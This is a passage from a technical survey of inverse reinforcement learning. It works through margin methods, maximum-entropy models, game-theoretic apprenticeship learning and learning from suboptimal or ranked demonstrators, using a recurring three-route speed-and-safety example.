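Maximising the margin for a given Euclidean length of the weights is the same rule as minimising that length for a given margin, as the change of variables in Abbeel and Ng's QP showed. Its one real advantage is that the expert still comes out best if the weights have length 1 and each policy's estimated feature expectations are off by less than half the margin. This is a reason to expect the reward to reproduce the behaviour, but it is not evidence about the expert's own weights. Before E opened, the rule gave a ratio of 1 : 1. The expert's refusal of E is consistent with that ratio, but the rule now gives 1 : 1.8, because E lies close to C and the rule changes the weights to increase the margin over E.

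Shehab and colleagues relate margin rules to opportunity cost, the economic idea that a rational agent maximises the value of a choice relative to the alternatives it gives up. This is weak support for margin rules, because the principle describes how someone with given preferences chooses between options. It doesn't imply that people's preferences make the gap in value between their best option and the alternatives as large as possible.

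*Sparsity* is the assumption that the expert cares about few things. It can be reasonable, but it often leaves several rewards tied. In an example from Shehab and colleagues, someone who moves from one place to another may like the destination or dislike the origin, and a reward with a single non-zero entry can express either. Their method applies the same preference for simplicity to rewards that vary over time, by looking for the explanation with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end of the recording, extending each stretch for as long as one constant reward can explain it. This finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time, but the expert's goals may have changed more often than that.

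A *prior belief* adds outside information explicitly. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from a guess at the expert's costs and find the nearest feasible costs by minimising the squared distance. The constraints are the duality conditions above, written for costs, so the problem is a QP. Like Qiao and Beling's Gaussian prior, it leaves a guess inside the cone unchanged and moves a guess outside it to the boundary, where C and E tie (last two rows of the table).

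Junca and Leiva insist that the guess must come from independent information, such as market prices, because a guess derived from the demonstrations would already be feasible. For experts who may not be optimal, they replace the requirement of optimality with a penalty on the expert's shortfall, and a parameter α sets the importance of the guess. They tested this version on a stock-keeping problem:

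| | Ordering a unit | Holding a unit | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values behind the demonstrator's policy | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Recovered with α = 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The resulting policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels. But the recovered values were all close to the guess, and the holding cost moved further from its true value, in the direction of the demonstrator's mistake. In another test, with an optimal expert, the error in the recovered costs grew as Junca and Leiva made the guess worse. They leave open how to choose α.

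### The case for an average reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose choosing the policy for a new environment by minimising the average loss over all feasible rewards when these are equally plausible. Relying on an arbitrary feasible reward is too optimistic. Minimising the loss under the worst feasible reward can be too cautious and is computationally hard in general.

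For a given reward R, the loss of a policy π is the best achievable value minus V(π). The best achievable value does not depend on π, so minimising the average loss means maximising the average of V(π). Value is linear in the reward, so the average of V(π) over many rewards equals the value of π under the average reward. A robot can therefore minimise its average loss by planning with the average, or *centroid*, of the set. The other rules have no supporting argument about performance in the new environment.

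The argument depends on how one averages. The feasible set is unbounded, so averaging requires a cutoff, and the table shows that a disc and a square give different ratios. The natural choice of giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can also favour some policies over others. In the original three-route example, drawing both weights uniformly between −1 and 1 makes A and B each best with probability 5/12, and C with probability 1/6. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such imbalances between policies can occur even when every state-action pair has its own reward.

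To remove the imbalance, they limit the size of the values, and of the losses from deviating once from the best policy, instead of limiting the rewards directly. Every deterministic policy then receives an equal share of the rewards in the environment where the expert acted, though not necessarily in the new one. For an expert with a deterministic policy, the centroid has a very simple form, up to scale and an added constant:

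- 1 for the expert's action in a state that the expert visits
- 0 for any other action in such a state
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in an unvisited state

Computing it doesn't require a model of the transitions. If the expert visits 20 states and each appears in at least 10 per cent of sufficiently long recordings, 60 such recordings are enough to obtain it exactly with 95 per cent confidence.

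This reward encourages the robot to repeat the expert's actions, which may not be what the expert wanted. In one simulation, the expert moved right across a grid for a few steps and stopped. Lazzati and Metelli then reversed the effect of every arrow action. The policy computed from the centroid still favoured the demonstrated actions in the squares the expert had visited, whereas an expert trying to reach the final square would have pressed the opposite arrow. Without features to link one state to another, averaging over all goals preserves little information beyond which actions the expert took.

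### Experts who usually take the better route

All these rules use the expert's choices only to decide which rewards are possible. Ziebart and colleagues also use how often the expert makes each choice. In their *maximum-entropy model*, when actions have certain outcomes, a path with feature totals f has probability

P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all paths. Equally good paths are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

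Suppose that over 100 days the expert takes C 80 times, A 15 times and B 5 times. No non-zero weights make all three routes optimal, so the feasible set contains only zero. A margin method that compares the expert's average scores, (0.75, 0.65), with the three routes cannot give the expert a positive lead over all of them. Under the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the ratio of two frequencies is the difference in value:

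0.75w₂ − 0.25w₁ = ln(80/15) = 1.67

0.75w₁ − 0.25w₂ = ln(80/5) = 2.77

The only solution is w = (5.0, 3.9). How often the expert lapses and takes each of the other two routes determines how much more reward C has than that route. Together, these two differences determine both the ratio and the scale of the weights.

Ziebart and colleagues object that margin methods struggle when no policy is clearly best. They attribute the difficulty to noise in the demonstrations, but add that the planner may also contribute. If its model leaves out part of what the expert sees, the expert's sensible behaviour can look inconsistent.

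In larger problems, one finds the weights by maximising the probability of the recorded paths. The gradient of the log-probability is the expert's average feature totals minus those the model predicts, so the search raises the weight of any feature the expert collects more of than predicted. At the optimum the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. Ziebart and colleagues compute the predictions without listing every path. A backward pass computes each action's share of the exponentiated rewards that lie ahead, and a forward pass uses these shares as probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state.

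The estimate depends on the assumed form of the expert's mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model of whole paths with one, used in Bayesian IRL, that applies the exponential rule to each action separately. Suppose three equally good paths lead to a destination and two of them share their first road. The path model gives each path a probability of 1/3. The action model gives 1/2 to the path with its own first road and 1/4 to each of the others. If a driver uses all three equally often, fitting the path model gives them equal rewards, while fitting the action model gives the separate path a lower reward.

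Nor does the model help with an expert who never lapses. If the expert always takes C, the probability of the data is a power of

1 / (1 + exp(−lead over A) + exp(−lead over B))

which keeps rising as the weights grow, so no finite weights are best. With a limit on their length, the estimate exists, but for large limits the smallest lead dominates the sum and the best weights point in the direction of the largest margin. For a perfectly consistent expert, the two approaches thus end up with nearly the same ratio.

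Shaping also survives. In a common extension to random outcomes, the expert maximises the expected reward plus β times the *entropy*, a measure of how random the actions are. Shehab and colleagues use a known formula for the rewards that produce a given policy in this model. With β = 1 it is

R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ν(s′)

where ν can be any function of the state. They allow the policy, the reward and ν to change over time. Even someone who knew every action probability exactly would have one free number per state at each time step, unless a list of features restricted the reward.

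### How quickly the estimate improves

With linear features and an expert who randomises in this way, one can ask how many recordings are enough to find the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for tasks with a fixed number of steps and a known β. Their estimator minimises

L(w) = J*(w) − w · μ̂_E

where μ̂_E is the average of the expert's feature totals over n recordings and J*(w) is the best achievable sum of reward and β times entropy. For any fixed policy this sum is a straight-line function of the weights. J* is the maximum of these functions, so L is convex.

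The main condition concerns the curvature of L, given by its matrix H of second derivatives at w*, the weights that would minimise L with unlimited data. Every eigenvalue of H must be at least some positive number λ, so L curves upwards in every direction at w*. Moving the weights along a direction with no curvature does not change the expert's behaviour, and these flat directions are the same for all weights. The condition therefore rules out redundant features and any shaping that the features can express.

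For a single choice, H is the covariance matrix of the features under the expert's choices, divided by β. With weights of (2, 2) and β = 1, the expert chooses C on 58 per cent of days and A and B on 21 per cent each. The curvature is 0.21 in the direction that trades speed against safety and 0.03 in the direction that raises both. After 100 days, standard large-sample theory gives a standard error of about 0.3 for the difference between the weights and 0.8 for their sum. After 400 days, both errors are half as large.

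The choices of a more reliable expert reveal less about the reward weights. With weights of (10, 10), the expert takes C on 98.7 per cent of days, and the curvature in the speed-against-safety direction is 32 times smaller.

The theorem states that once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*) ≤ constant × [d* ln(1/δ)/n + B² ln²(1/δ)/(λn²)]

where B limits the length of the feature totals. The *effective dimension* d* equals β times the number of features if the expert follows the model exactly and actions have certain outcomes. In general it is at most B²/λ. The squared error therefore falls as 1/n, and ten times as many recordings reduce the error itself by a factor of about 3.2. Earlier analyses of weight recovery required the data to cover all states, which this one does not.

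The error on the left weights each direction in proportion to its curvature. The ordinary squared distance can be up to 1/λ times as large, so the reward weights of two nearly redundant features can be very inaccurate even when this error is small. If the expert doesn't follow the model, w* is only the best fit and may not describe what the expert wants.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no other estimator can have a better rate. Even if the weights are known to lie in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, for any estimator that neighbourhood contains weights for which the squared error is at least a constant times βk/n with probability at least one half, where k is the number of features. This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the expert follows the model and outcomes are certain. With random outcomes, d* can exceed βk, so a gap between the bounds may remain.

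Random outcomes also separate this estimator from maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. The two losses, with the likelihood multiplied by β, differ by the sum over each recording of

value of the state actually reached − expected value of the next state

This difference measures luck, so it is zero if outcomes are certain and averages to zero over unlimited data. The two methods agree in both cases. With a finite set of recordings and random outcomes, the difference makes the likelihood problem non-convex in general, while L stays convex. Maximum likelihood may use the data better, because it scores the expert only on actions and not on their lucky or unlucky results. It is an open question whether any estimator can be both statistically optimal and tractable in this case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are purely theoretical,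 with no experiments.

None of this applies to hard-margin QPs. Without the entropy term, J*(w) is the value of the best policy, so it has no curvature except where the best policy changes. In the route example, J*(w) equals the value of C throughout the wedge from 1 : 3 to 3 : 1. If the expert always takes C, then L is zero on the whole wedge, however many recordings there are. A QP still returns a single answer, but only because it minimises the squared weights.

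### Giving the expert new choices

A better way to narrow the set is to change the environment. Each environment produces its own cone, and the expert's weights must lie in all of them. Suppose C closes and the expert takes A. Speed must then be worth at least as much as safety, so the range shrinks to between 1 : 1 and 3 : 1. Next, the observer could offer a choice between A and a new route with scores (0.5, 1). The new route is better only if speed is worth less than twice as much as safety, so choosing it would narrow the range to between 1 : 1 and 2 : 1, and choosing A would narrow it to between 2 : 1 and 3 : 1.

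Changing the transition probabilities also helps reveal shaping, because a shaping term that cancels under one set of probabilities generally doesn't cancel under another. If the expert is entropy-regularised, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward up to an added constant.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to choose when each demonstration is expensive. The learner has a finite list of environments with the same linear reward and different dynamics, meaning different transition probabilities or starting states. Their procedure builds on Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's curvature matrix:

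1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn until the weight estimate is roughly right.
2. At the current estimate, compute how much curvature each environment would add in the directions where the accumulated curvature is still small.
3. Ask for the next demonstration where this gain is largest, update the weights and return to step 2.

After n rounds with m recordings each, the robot's loss of value in the worst environment on the list is at most proportional to 1/(nm), up to logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects only the warm-up in step 1. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for directions of the reward that matter there but are not revealed by any listed environment. More demonstrations in the listed environments can't reduce this term.

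In simulations with 20 states and five actions, Villin and colleagues collected 100 recordings from lists of 10 environments and tested the results on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss of value, multiplied by 100. In the evenly diverse lists, rewards transfer about equally badly between any two environments, while in the unevenly diverse lists, some pairs are much more alike than others.

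| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Rewards inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a policy that copied the expert. The usual argument for inferring a reward is that it remains valid when the environment changes, but here that was true only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Actively choosing environments made little difference on the evenly diverse lists, where using each environment in turn was already close to the best plan.

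The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee requires one. On a list of 100 mazes, it needed 20 recordings to reach the worst-case loss that taking turns reached with 100. It often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all reachable squares are worth the same. The experts in all these tests were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly, with a known β.

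## Learning from demonstrators who are not optimal

Suppose the driver in the three-route example takes the fast route A on 45 per cent of days, the safe route B on 35 per cent and the all-round route C on 20 per cent. The driver's feature expectations are then (0.6, 0.5) for speed and safety. For this behaviour to be at least as good as always taking A, always taking B and always taking C, the weights must satisfy

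0.5w₂ ≥ 0.4w₁, 0.6w₁ ≥ 0.5w₂ and 0.15w₁ + 0.25w₂ ≤ 0

The first two inequalities give 0.6w₁ ≥ 0.4w₁, so w₁ cannot be negative, and then neither can w₂. The third therefore forces both to be zero, so no informative linear reward makes this driver optimal.

Slack gives the program a solution but does not explain the behaviour. Take maximum margin planning, with losses L_A, L_B and L_C for the three routes. If the penalty λ on the size of the weights is small enough, the solution makes the routes tie once the losses are added:

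w₁ + L_A = w₂ + L_B = 0.75(w₁ + w₂) + L_C

The driver's percentages do not appear in these equations, so a driver who took the same three routes in other proportions would get the same weights, and only the slack would change. If all the losses are 1, the weights are zero and the slack is 1. If the designer gives C a loss of 0, the slack is 0.8 and the weights are (2, 2), the same as for a driver who takes C every day. Those weights come from the designer's decision to treat C as correct. The slack does not show whether the driver made mistakes, wanted different things on different days or responded to something the features leave out.

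The maximum-entropy model does use the percentages, but it fits them with weights of about (−1.2, −1.5), which would mean that C is rare because the driver dislikes both speed and safety. A person would probably reject this explanation at once, knowing that speed and safety are desirable in a route, but an algorithm can use that knowledge only if the designer supplies it.

### A game against the reward weights

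Syed and Schapire build in the knowledge of which features are desirable. The designer defines every feature so that more of it is better, and the true weights are then non-negative and, by choice of scale, add up to 1. Nothing else about them is known. The learner looks for the policy with the largest lead over the expert under the least favourable weights:

v* = max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E)

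This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses a policy or a mixture of policies, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights. A weighted average is never below its smallest term, so the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest.

| Learner's choice | Lead in speed | Lead in safety | Guaranteed lead |
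|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| B | −0.60 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C on 90% of days, A on 10% | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The mixture in the last row is the best choice. It outperforms the driver by 0.175 under every admissible pair of weights, even though the learner has no information about how much the driver values speed relative to safety.

The *game value* v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent had to announce the weights first. The learner could then compute the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. In the example, the opponent would announce (0.75, 0.25), under which A and C each score 0.175 higher than the driver. These weights are the worst case for the learner, not an estimate of what the driver wants.

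One could solve a small game of this kind as a linear program with one variable per deterministic policy, but even a modest MDP has far too many policies. Syed and Schapire adapted an algorithm by Freund and Schapire for very large games. It starts with equal weights and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
2. Compute its lead over the expert in each feature.
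3. Multiply each feature's weight by exp(−η × lead), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The weight on a feature falls when the latest policy does better than the expert on that feature, and rises when it does worse. At the end, the learner picks one of the computed policies uniformly at random and follows it for the whole run.

With η = 1, the planner chooses C in the first 11 rounds of the route example. C's lead is smaller in speed than in safety, so the weight on speed rises from 0.5 to just over 0.75. In round 12 the planner chooses A, which lowers the weight on speed. From then on it chooses C nine times for each time it chooses A, which is the best mixture. The formula in the proof gives much smaller steps.

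The guarantee is one-sided. With high probability, the learned policy satisfies

V(π) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

with no upper limit, unlike Abbeel and Ng's two-sided guarantee. If planning is exact and the recordings are long enough, the number of rounds that suffices is

(9 ln k)/(2(1 − γ)²(ε/3)²)

where k is the number of features. Going from 15 features to 1,500 multiplies this number by only 2.7, while the bound for the projection variant grows a hundredfold. The constant is larger, however. With 15 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 11,000 rounds. The sharper bound for the projection variant gives 1,500, although that figure treats the expert's feature expectations as exact and this one allows for errors in them.

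### What the designer's assumptions contribute

Syed and Schapire tested the game method in a simulator of a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection variant's policy matched the expert's speed and collision rate, while the game method's policy drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and left the road eight times per second. The projection variant's policy matched these figures exactly, while the game method's policy drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road.

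The algorithm behaved the same way without an expert. In that case, it sets μ_E to zero and maximises the policy's value under the worst-case weights. With the bad expert, then, the improvement seems to have come from the designer's knowledge of which features are good, and the demonstrations made no visible contribution.

A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. If every feature is paired with its negative, a lead in one is a deficit in the other, so the game value v* is zero and the method returns to copying the expert. Syed and Schapire recommend adding the negative only where there is real doubt, but even one pair makes v* zero. Suppose the designer knows that safety is good but is unsure about speed. The learner must then match the driver's speed score of 0.6 exactly. Taking C on 80 per cent of days and B on the rest does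 so and raises the safety score from 0.5 to 0.8. But the guaranteed lead is zero with or without this improvement, so the objective does not favour it.

The units of the features also matter, because the opponent compares leads across features. If the designer measures speed in units one tenth the size, C leads the driver by 1.5 in speed and 0.25 in safety. The best mixture then takes C on 84 per cent of days and B, instead of A, on the other 16 per cent. A designer therefore has to decide what amounts of speed and safety count as equal before using the method.

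The game method normally needs a model of the environment. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates the transition probabilities from the expert's recordings. It uses the estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often and sends every other transition to an imaginary dead state, which gives the learner a strong incentive to stay where the expert has been. Their guarantee requires a number of recordings that grows with the cube of the number of states.

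### A single linear program

A year later, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated planning with one LP. The unknowns are the learner's occupancy measure ρ and the guaranteed lead B. The program is to

maximise B

subject to B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) ρ(s, a) − μ_E,ᵢ for every feature i,

the flow constraints, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0

The sum in the first constraint is the learner's feature expectation for feature i, so B cannot exceed the smallest lead. The size of the program does not depend on the number of policies. For a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and 15 features, it has 1,281 unknowns, 256 flow equations and 15 feature inequalities.

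The learner's policy follows by the same division that turns a mixture into a single policy:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

Syed and colleagues prove that this policy has the occupancy measure ρ. For a fixed policy, the discounted visits satisfy a system of linear equations with as many equations as unknowns, and the system has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Both ρ, by construction, and the policy's true discounted visits solve the system, so they are equal. The result is a single *stationary* policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

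In the route example, the LP returns ρ = (0.1, 0, 0.9) and B = 0.175. The solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint. Those on the feature inequalities are the opponent's weights, (0.75, 0.25), and show which features limit the learner's lead.

The linear program has the same guarantee as the game method and ran up to 100 times faster in tests by Syed and colleagues, but its policies can be worse. The team compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three experts, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the others. They then calculated the value of the resulting policies under 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors.

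| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off road per second | Expert's value | Game method | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| "Avoid" | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| "Road" | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both methods beat every expert on average, and the game method always had the highest average. When all the weight was on the expert's own best feature, the two methods and the expert had equal values. The averages are too high for weights that add up to 1. The discounted features cannot exceed 10 for speed and 5 for each of the others, so no policy could average more than 6.7. The random weights were therefore probably not rescaled to add up to 1, which affects all the averages but not the order within a row.

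Syed and colleagues attribute the LP's weaker results to ties between policies. No policy can beat the "fast" expert on speed, so the best guaranteed lead is zero. Every policy that is equally fast and no worse on the other features achieves this lead, and the solver may return any of them. Suppose, in the route example, that a driver always takes A and that a new route F is just as fast but safer, with scores (1, 0.5). A and F both have a guaranteed lead of zero, so the LP may return either. The game method never returns A, because its weights stay above zero and F scores higher than A under any positive weights. This probably accounts for much of the game method's advantage in the driving test. A second LP that held B at its optimum and maximised the total lead would also return F.

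### Beating each demonstration

A learner that meets a guarantee about averages can still do worse than the driver on particular days. The mixture of C and A beats the driver's average scores, but on a day when the driver would have taken A, the learner will usually arrive later, which gives the driver reason to be dissatisfied if speed mattered that day.

*Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022) sets a stricter goal, to do better than every demonstration on every feature. When this is out of reach, the method minimises the remaining shortfall, the *subdominance*. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, use the same measure. Their features are costs, so less is better. If f_j is the learner's total for feature j and f̃_j is the demonstration's total, the subdominance is

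Σⱼ max(0, αⱼ(f_j − f̃_j) + 1)

It is zero when the learner beats the demonstration by at least 1/αⱼ on every feature. As in a support vector machine, only the demonstrations that the learner doesn't yet beat by the margin influence the solution. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat, so they soon stop influencing it, and nobody has to label them. The number of demonstrations that still influence the solution gives a bound on future performance. If 12 of 100 do so at the optimum, the learner is expected to do at least as well as a new demonstration, on every feature, at least 88 per cent of the time. The bound assumes that the achievable feature totals form a convex set.

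Shah and colleagues use subdominance to train a policy directly, without computing reward weights. In one of their tests, non-expert players steered a simulated lunar lander with a game controller and scored 173 on average. The main version of the method scored 193, while behavioural cloning and the other rival methods all had negative scores. Four other versions of their method also scored far below the players, so its success seems to depend on the details of training.

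### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

None of these methods narrows down what the demonstrators want. An imperfect demonstrator can be more useful for this than a perfect one, if the observer knows roughly how imperfect the demonstrator is.

Seeing an optimal driver avoid a lake sets no upper limit on the penalty for entering it. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add demonstrators whose value is below the optimal expert's by at most a known amount. Their motivating case is a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and trainees. If a trainee cuts across the grass and still loses at most a second, the penalty for driving on grass cannot be large. In the route example, if the expert takes C, the ratio of the speed weight to the safety weight can be anywhere between 1:3 and 3:1. If the weights add up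 to 1 and a second driver takes A and loses at most 0.2, the speed weight w₁ must be at least 0.55, which narrows the ratio to between 11:9 and 3:1.

A second demonstrator adds no information if they behave exactly like the first, or if the bound on their loss is as large as the largest possible loss. Rare actions are also weak evidence. If a demonstrator takes an action with probability 0.05, a bound of ξ on their total loss only limits the disadvantage of that action to 20ξ. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, the number of samples needed from the imperfect demonstrators grows in inverse proportion to the probability of their rarest action.

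Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert altogether. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound εₖ on the loss of value. In the conditions for the feasible set, the equation that required a single expert to be optimal becomes one inequality per demonstrator:

Σ p₀(s) v(s) − w · μₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

The inequalities that make Σ p₀(s) v(s) an upper bound on the value of every policy stay the same. All demonstrators share one set of values v, because the best achievable value does not depend on who is demonstrating. Each new demonstrator adds one linear constraint. In the theory, rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes the scale of the bounds.

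The constraints can reveal an optimal policy that nobody demonstrated. Suppose one driver always takes route A, another always takes route B, and the true weights are (0.6, 0.4). Route C is the best, with a value of 0.75, so the drivers lose 0.15 and 0.35 respectively. The table shows which non-negative weights that sum to 1 are feasible under different declared bounds.

| Bound for A's driver | Bound for B's driver | Feasible weights on speed | Best route |
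|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.6 | C |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.65 | C |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | A, B or C |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | None | |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.75 to 0.85 | A |

In the first two rows, C ranks first under every feasible reward. In the last row, the observer wrongly declares A's driver optimal, as ordinary IRL would, and infers a reward under which A is best.

The game value v* is the smallest loss the expert can have under any admissible weights, so no weights are feasible if the declared bound is below v*. For the driver who mixes all three routes, v* is 0.175, as before. An observer can therefore compute v* first and rule out any declared bound below it.

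### When the true optimum can be recovered

Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that it removes at least one exactly when the new bound is smaller than the newcomer's loss under some reward that was still feasible. They also give a simpler sufficient condition, which is that the newcomer's declared bound is below α/N. Here α is the share of discounted time the newcomer spends in state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and N is the number of pairs the earlier demonstrators visited between them. Such a bound excludes the reward that is equal on those N pairs and zero elsewhere, because that reward makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal but gives the newcomer a loss of α/N. This condition is very demanding, since with α = 0.2 and N = 100 the bound would have to be below 0.002.

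Two further theorems limit how much the truly optimal policy can lose under a feasible reward. In the first, the limit is small if some weighting of the demonstrators gives both an average occupancy measure close to the optimal policy's and a small average bound. This is unsurprising, since demonstrators weighted this way are close to optimal on average.

The second theorem requires no near-optimal demonstrator. Let r̃ be a wrong reward, under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, and let r′ be a correct one. Writing ρ* and ρₖ for the occupancy measures of the optimal policy and demonstrator k, the demonstrator's loss under r̃ is

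loss of ρ* under r̃ + (r̃ − r′) · (ρ* − ρₖ) + loss of ρₖ under r′

The first term is greater than δ. If the second is not negative and the third is within δ of the declared bound, the total exceeds the bound, and the constraint excludes r̃. The theorem requires a suitable demonstrator and correct reward for every such r̃. In the second row of the table, for example, the weights (0.8, 0.2) are wrong because C loses 0.05 to A. Under the correct weights (0.65, 0.35), B's driver loses exactly the declared 0.4. Switching to the wrong weights lowers B's value by 0.15 and leaves C's unchanged, so B's driver would lose 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is more than the bound.

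This argument works only if the bounds are true and nearly exact for the relevant demonstrators. A bound that is too loose never becomes active, and one that is too tight may exclude the true reward.

Some knowledge comes as a comparison. If the observer knows that demonstrator i outperforms demonstrator j by at least g, Kim and colleagues add

w · (μᵢ − μⱼ) ≥ g

In the second row of the table, knowing that A's driver outperforms B's by at least 0.1 would narrow the weights on speed to between 0.55 and 0.65. Such constraints also exclude any reward that is the same everywhere, which would otherwise remain feasible. Without these constraints, Kim and colleagues choose from the feasible set by maximising the average demonstrator's lead over a baseline policy that the designer considers clearly worse.

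### Tests with partial knowledge

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that each teleport an agent from an entrance to an exit. In one case, demonstrator k knew k of the portals, so the last demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Each demonstrator supplied 100 recordings of 40 steps. The table shows the truly optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

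| | Constraints, 1 demonstrator | Constraints, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more interesting because no demonstrator was close to optimal. The maximum-entropy baseline hardly improved with more demonstrators, because it fits one reward to the pooled behaviour, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal. Kim and colleagues prove that even when one demonstrator is nearly optimal, the best-fitting reward favours the bad action if the data include enough bad demonstrators. Bad demonstrators do not affect the constraint-based approach when their bounds are generous, because their constraints then exclude no rewards.

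A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it would get a perfect score of zero on this metric. The preference for rewards that separate the demonstrators from the baseline policy excludes this trivial answer, but the score alone does not measure how informative the inferred rewards are. The experiment also used the same bound, 0.1, for every demonstrator and the same noise level in every maximum-entropy model, so it did not test how much it helps to know which demonstrators were better.

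The other test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. Kim and colleagues trained the model to score answers, then checked how often it scored a correct chain above a chain with one wrong tool name. This rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 0.323, worse than guessing.

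This version trains a neural network with penalties for violating the constraints, so it is not a linear program and the guarantees of convexity no longer apply. It also used baseline answers, which the maximum-entropy method did not have. These answers consisted entirely of the placeholder that demonstrators wrote when they did not know a tool, so maximising the demonstrators' lead over them largely cancels the demonstrators' mistakes and leaves the correct calls to be rewarded. Because of this advantage, the result does not show how much the declared bounds contributed.

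Someone has to supply the bounds, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest treating unknown bounds as settings, starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking results on separate data. An empty feasible set is a sign that the bounds are too tight, but bounds can be wrong without making the set empty, as in the last row of the table above. Supplying bounds is also somewhat circular, since the observer must state a loss in units of a reward that nobody knows yet. For example, a racing team can measure its loss in seconds only because it already knows that time matters.

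### Ranked demonstrators

Ranking demonstrators is often easier than saying how much better one is than another. Each comparison is a margin constraint between two demonstrators. If a passenger ranks C above A and A above B, then w₁ ≥ w₂ and 3w₂ ≥ w₁, so speed is worth between one and three times as much as safety. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that randomly chosen comparisons reduce the remaining ambiguity exponentially. A comparison that follows from earlier ones does not reduce the ambiguity.

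Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, turn such judgements into a margin problem. They sort the demonstrators into ranks and, for each pair of neighbouring ranks r and r + 1, look for two thresholds aᵣ ≤ bᵣ. The program is to

maximise Σᵣ (bᵣ − aᵣ) − a penalty on total slack

subject to

w · μᵢ ≤ aᵣ + slack for every demonstrator i in rank r,

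w · μᵢ ≥ bᵣ − slack for every demonstrator i in rank r + 1,

bᵣ ≤ aᵣ₊₁ and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

The program contains only the demonstrators' feature expectations, so solving it requires no planner or model of the environment. Its objective is the sum of the gaps between ranks, so a large gap can offset a gap of zero. With B, A and C ranked in ascending order and no slack allowed, the weights are (0.95, 0.32), and A and C tie. Maximising the smallest gap instead gives weights of (0.81, 0.58), which separate all three.

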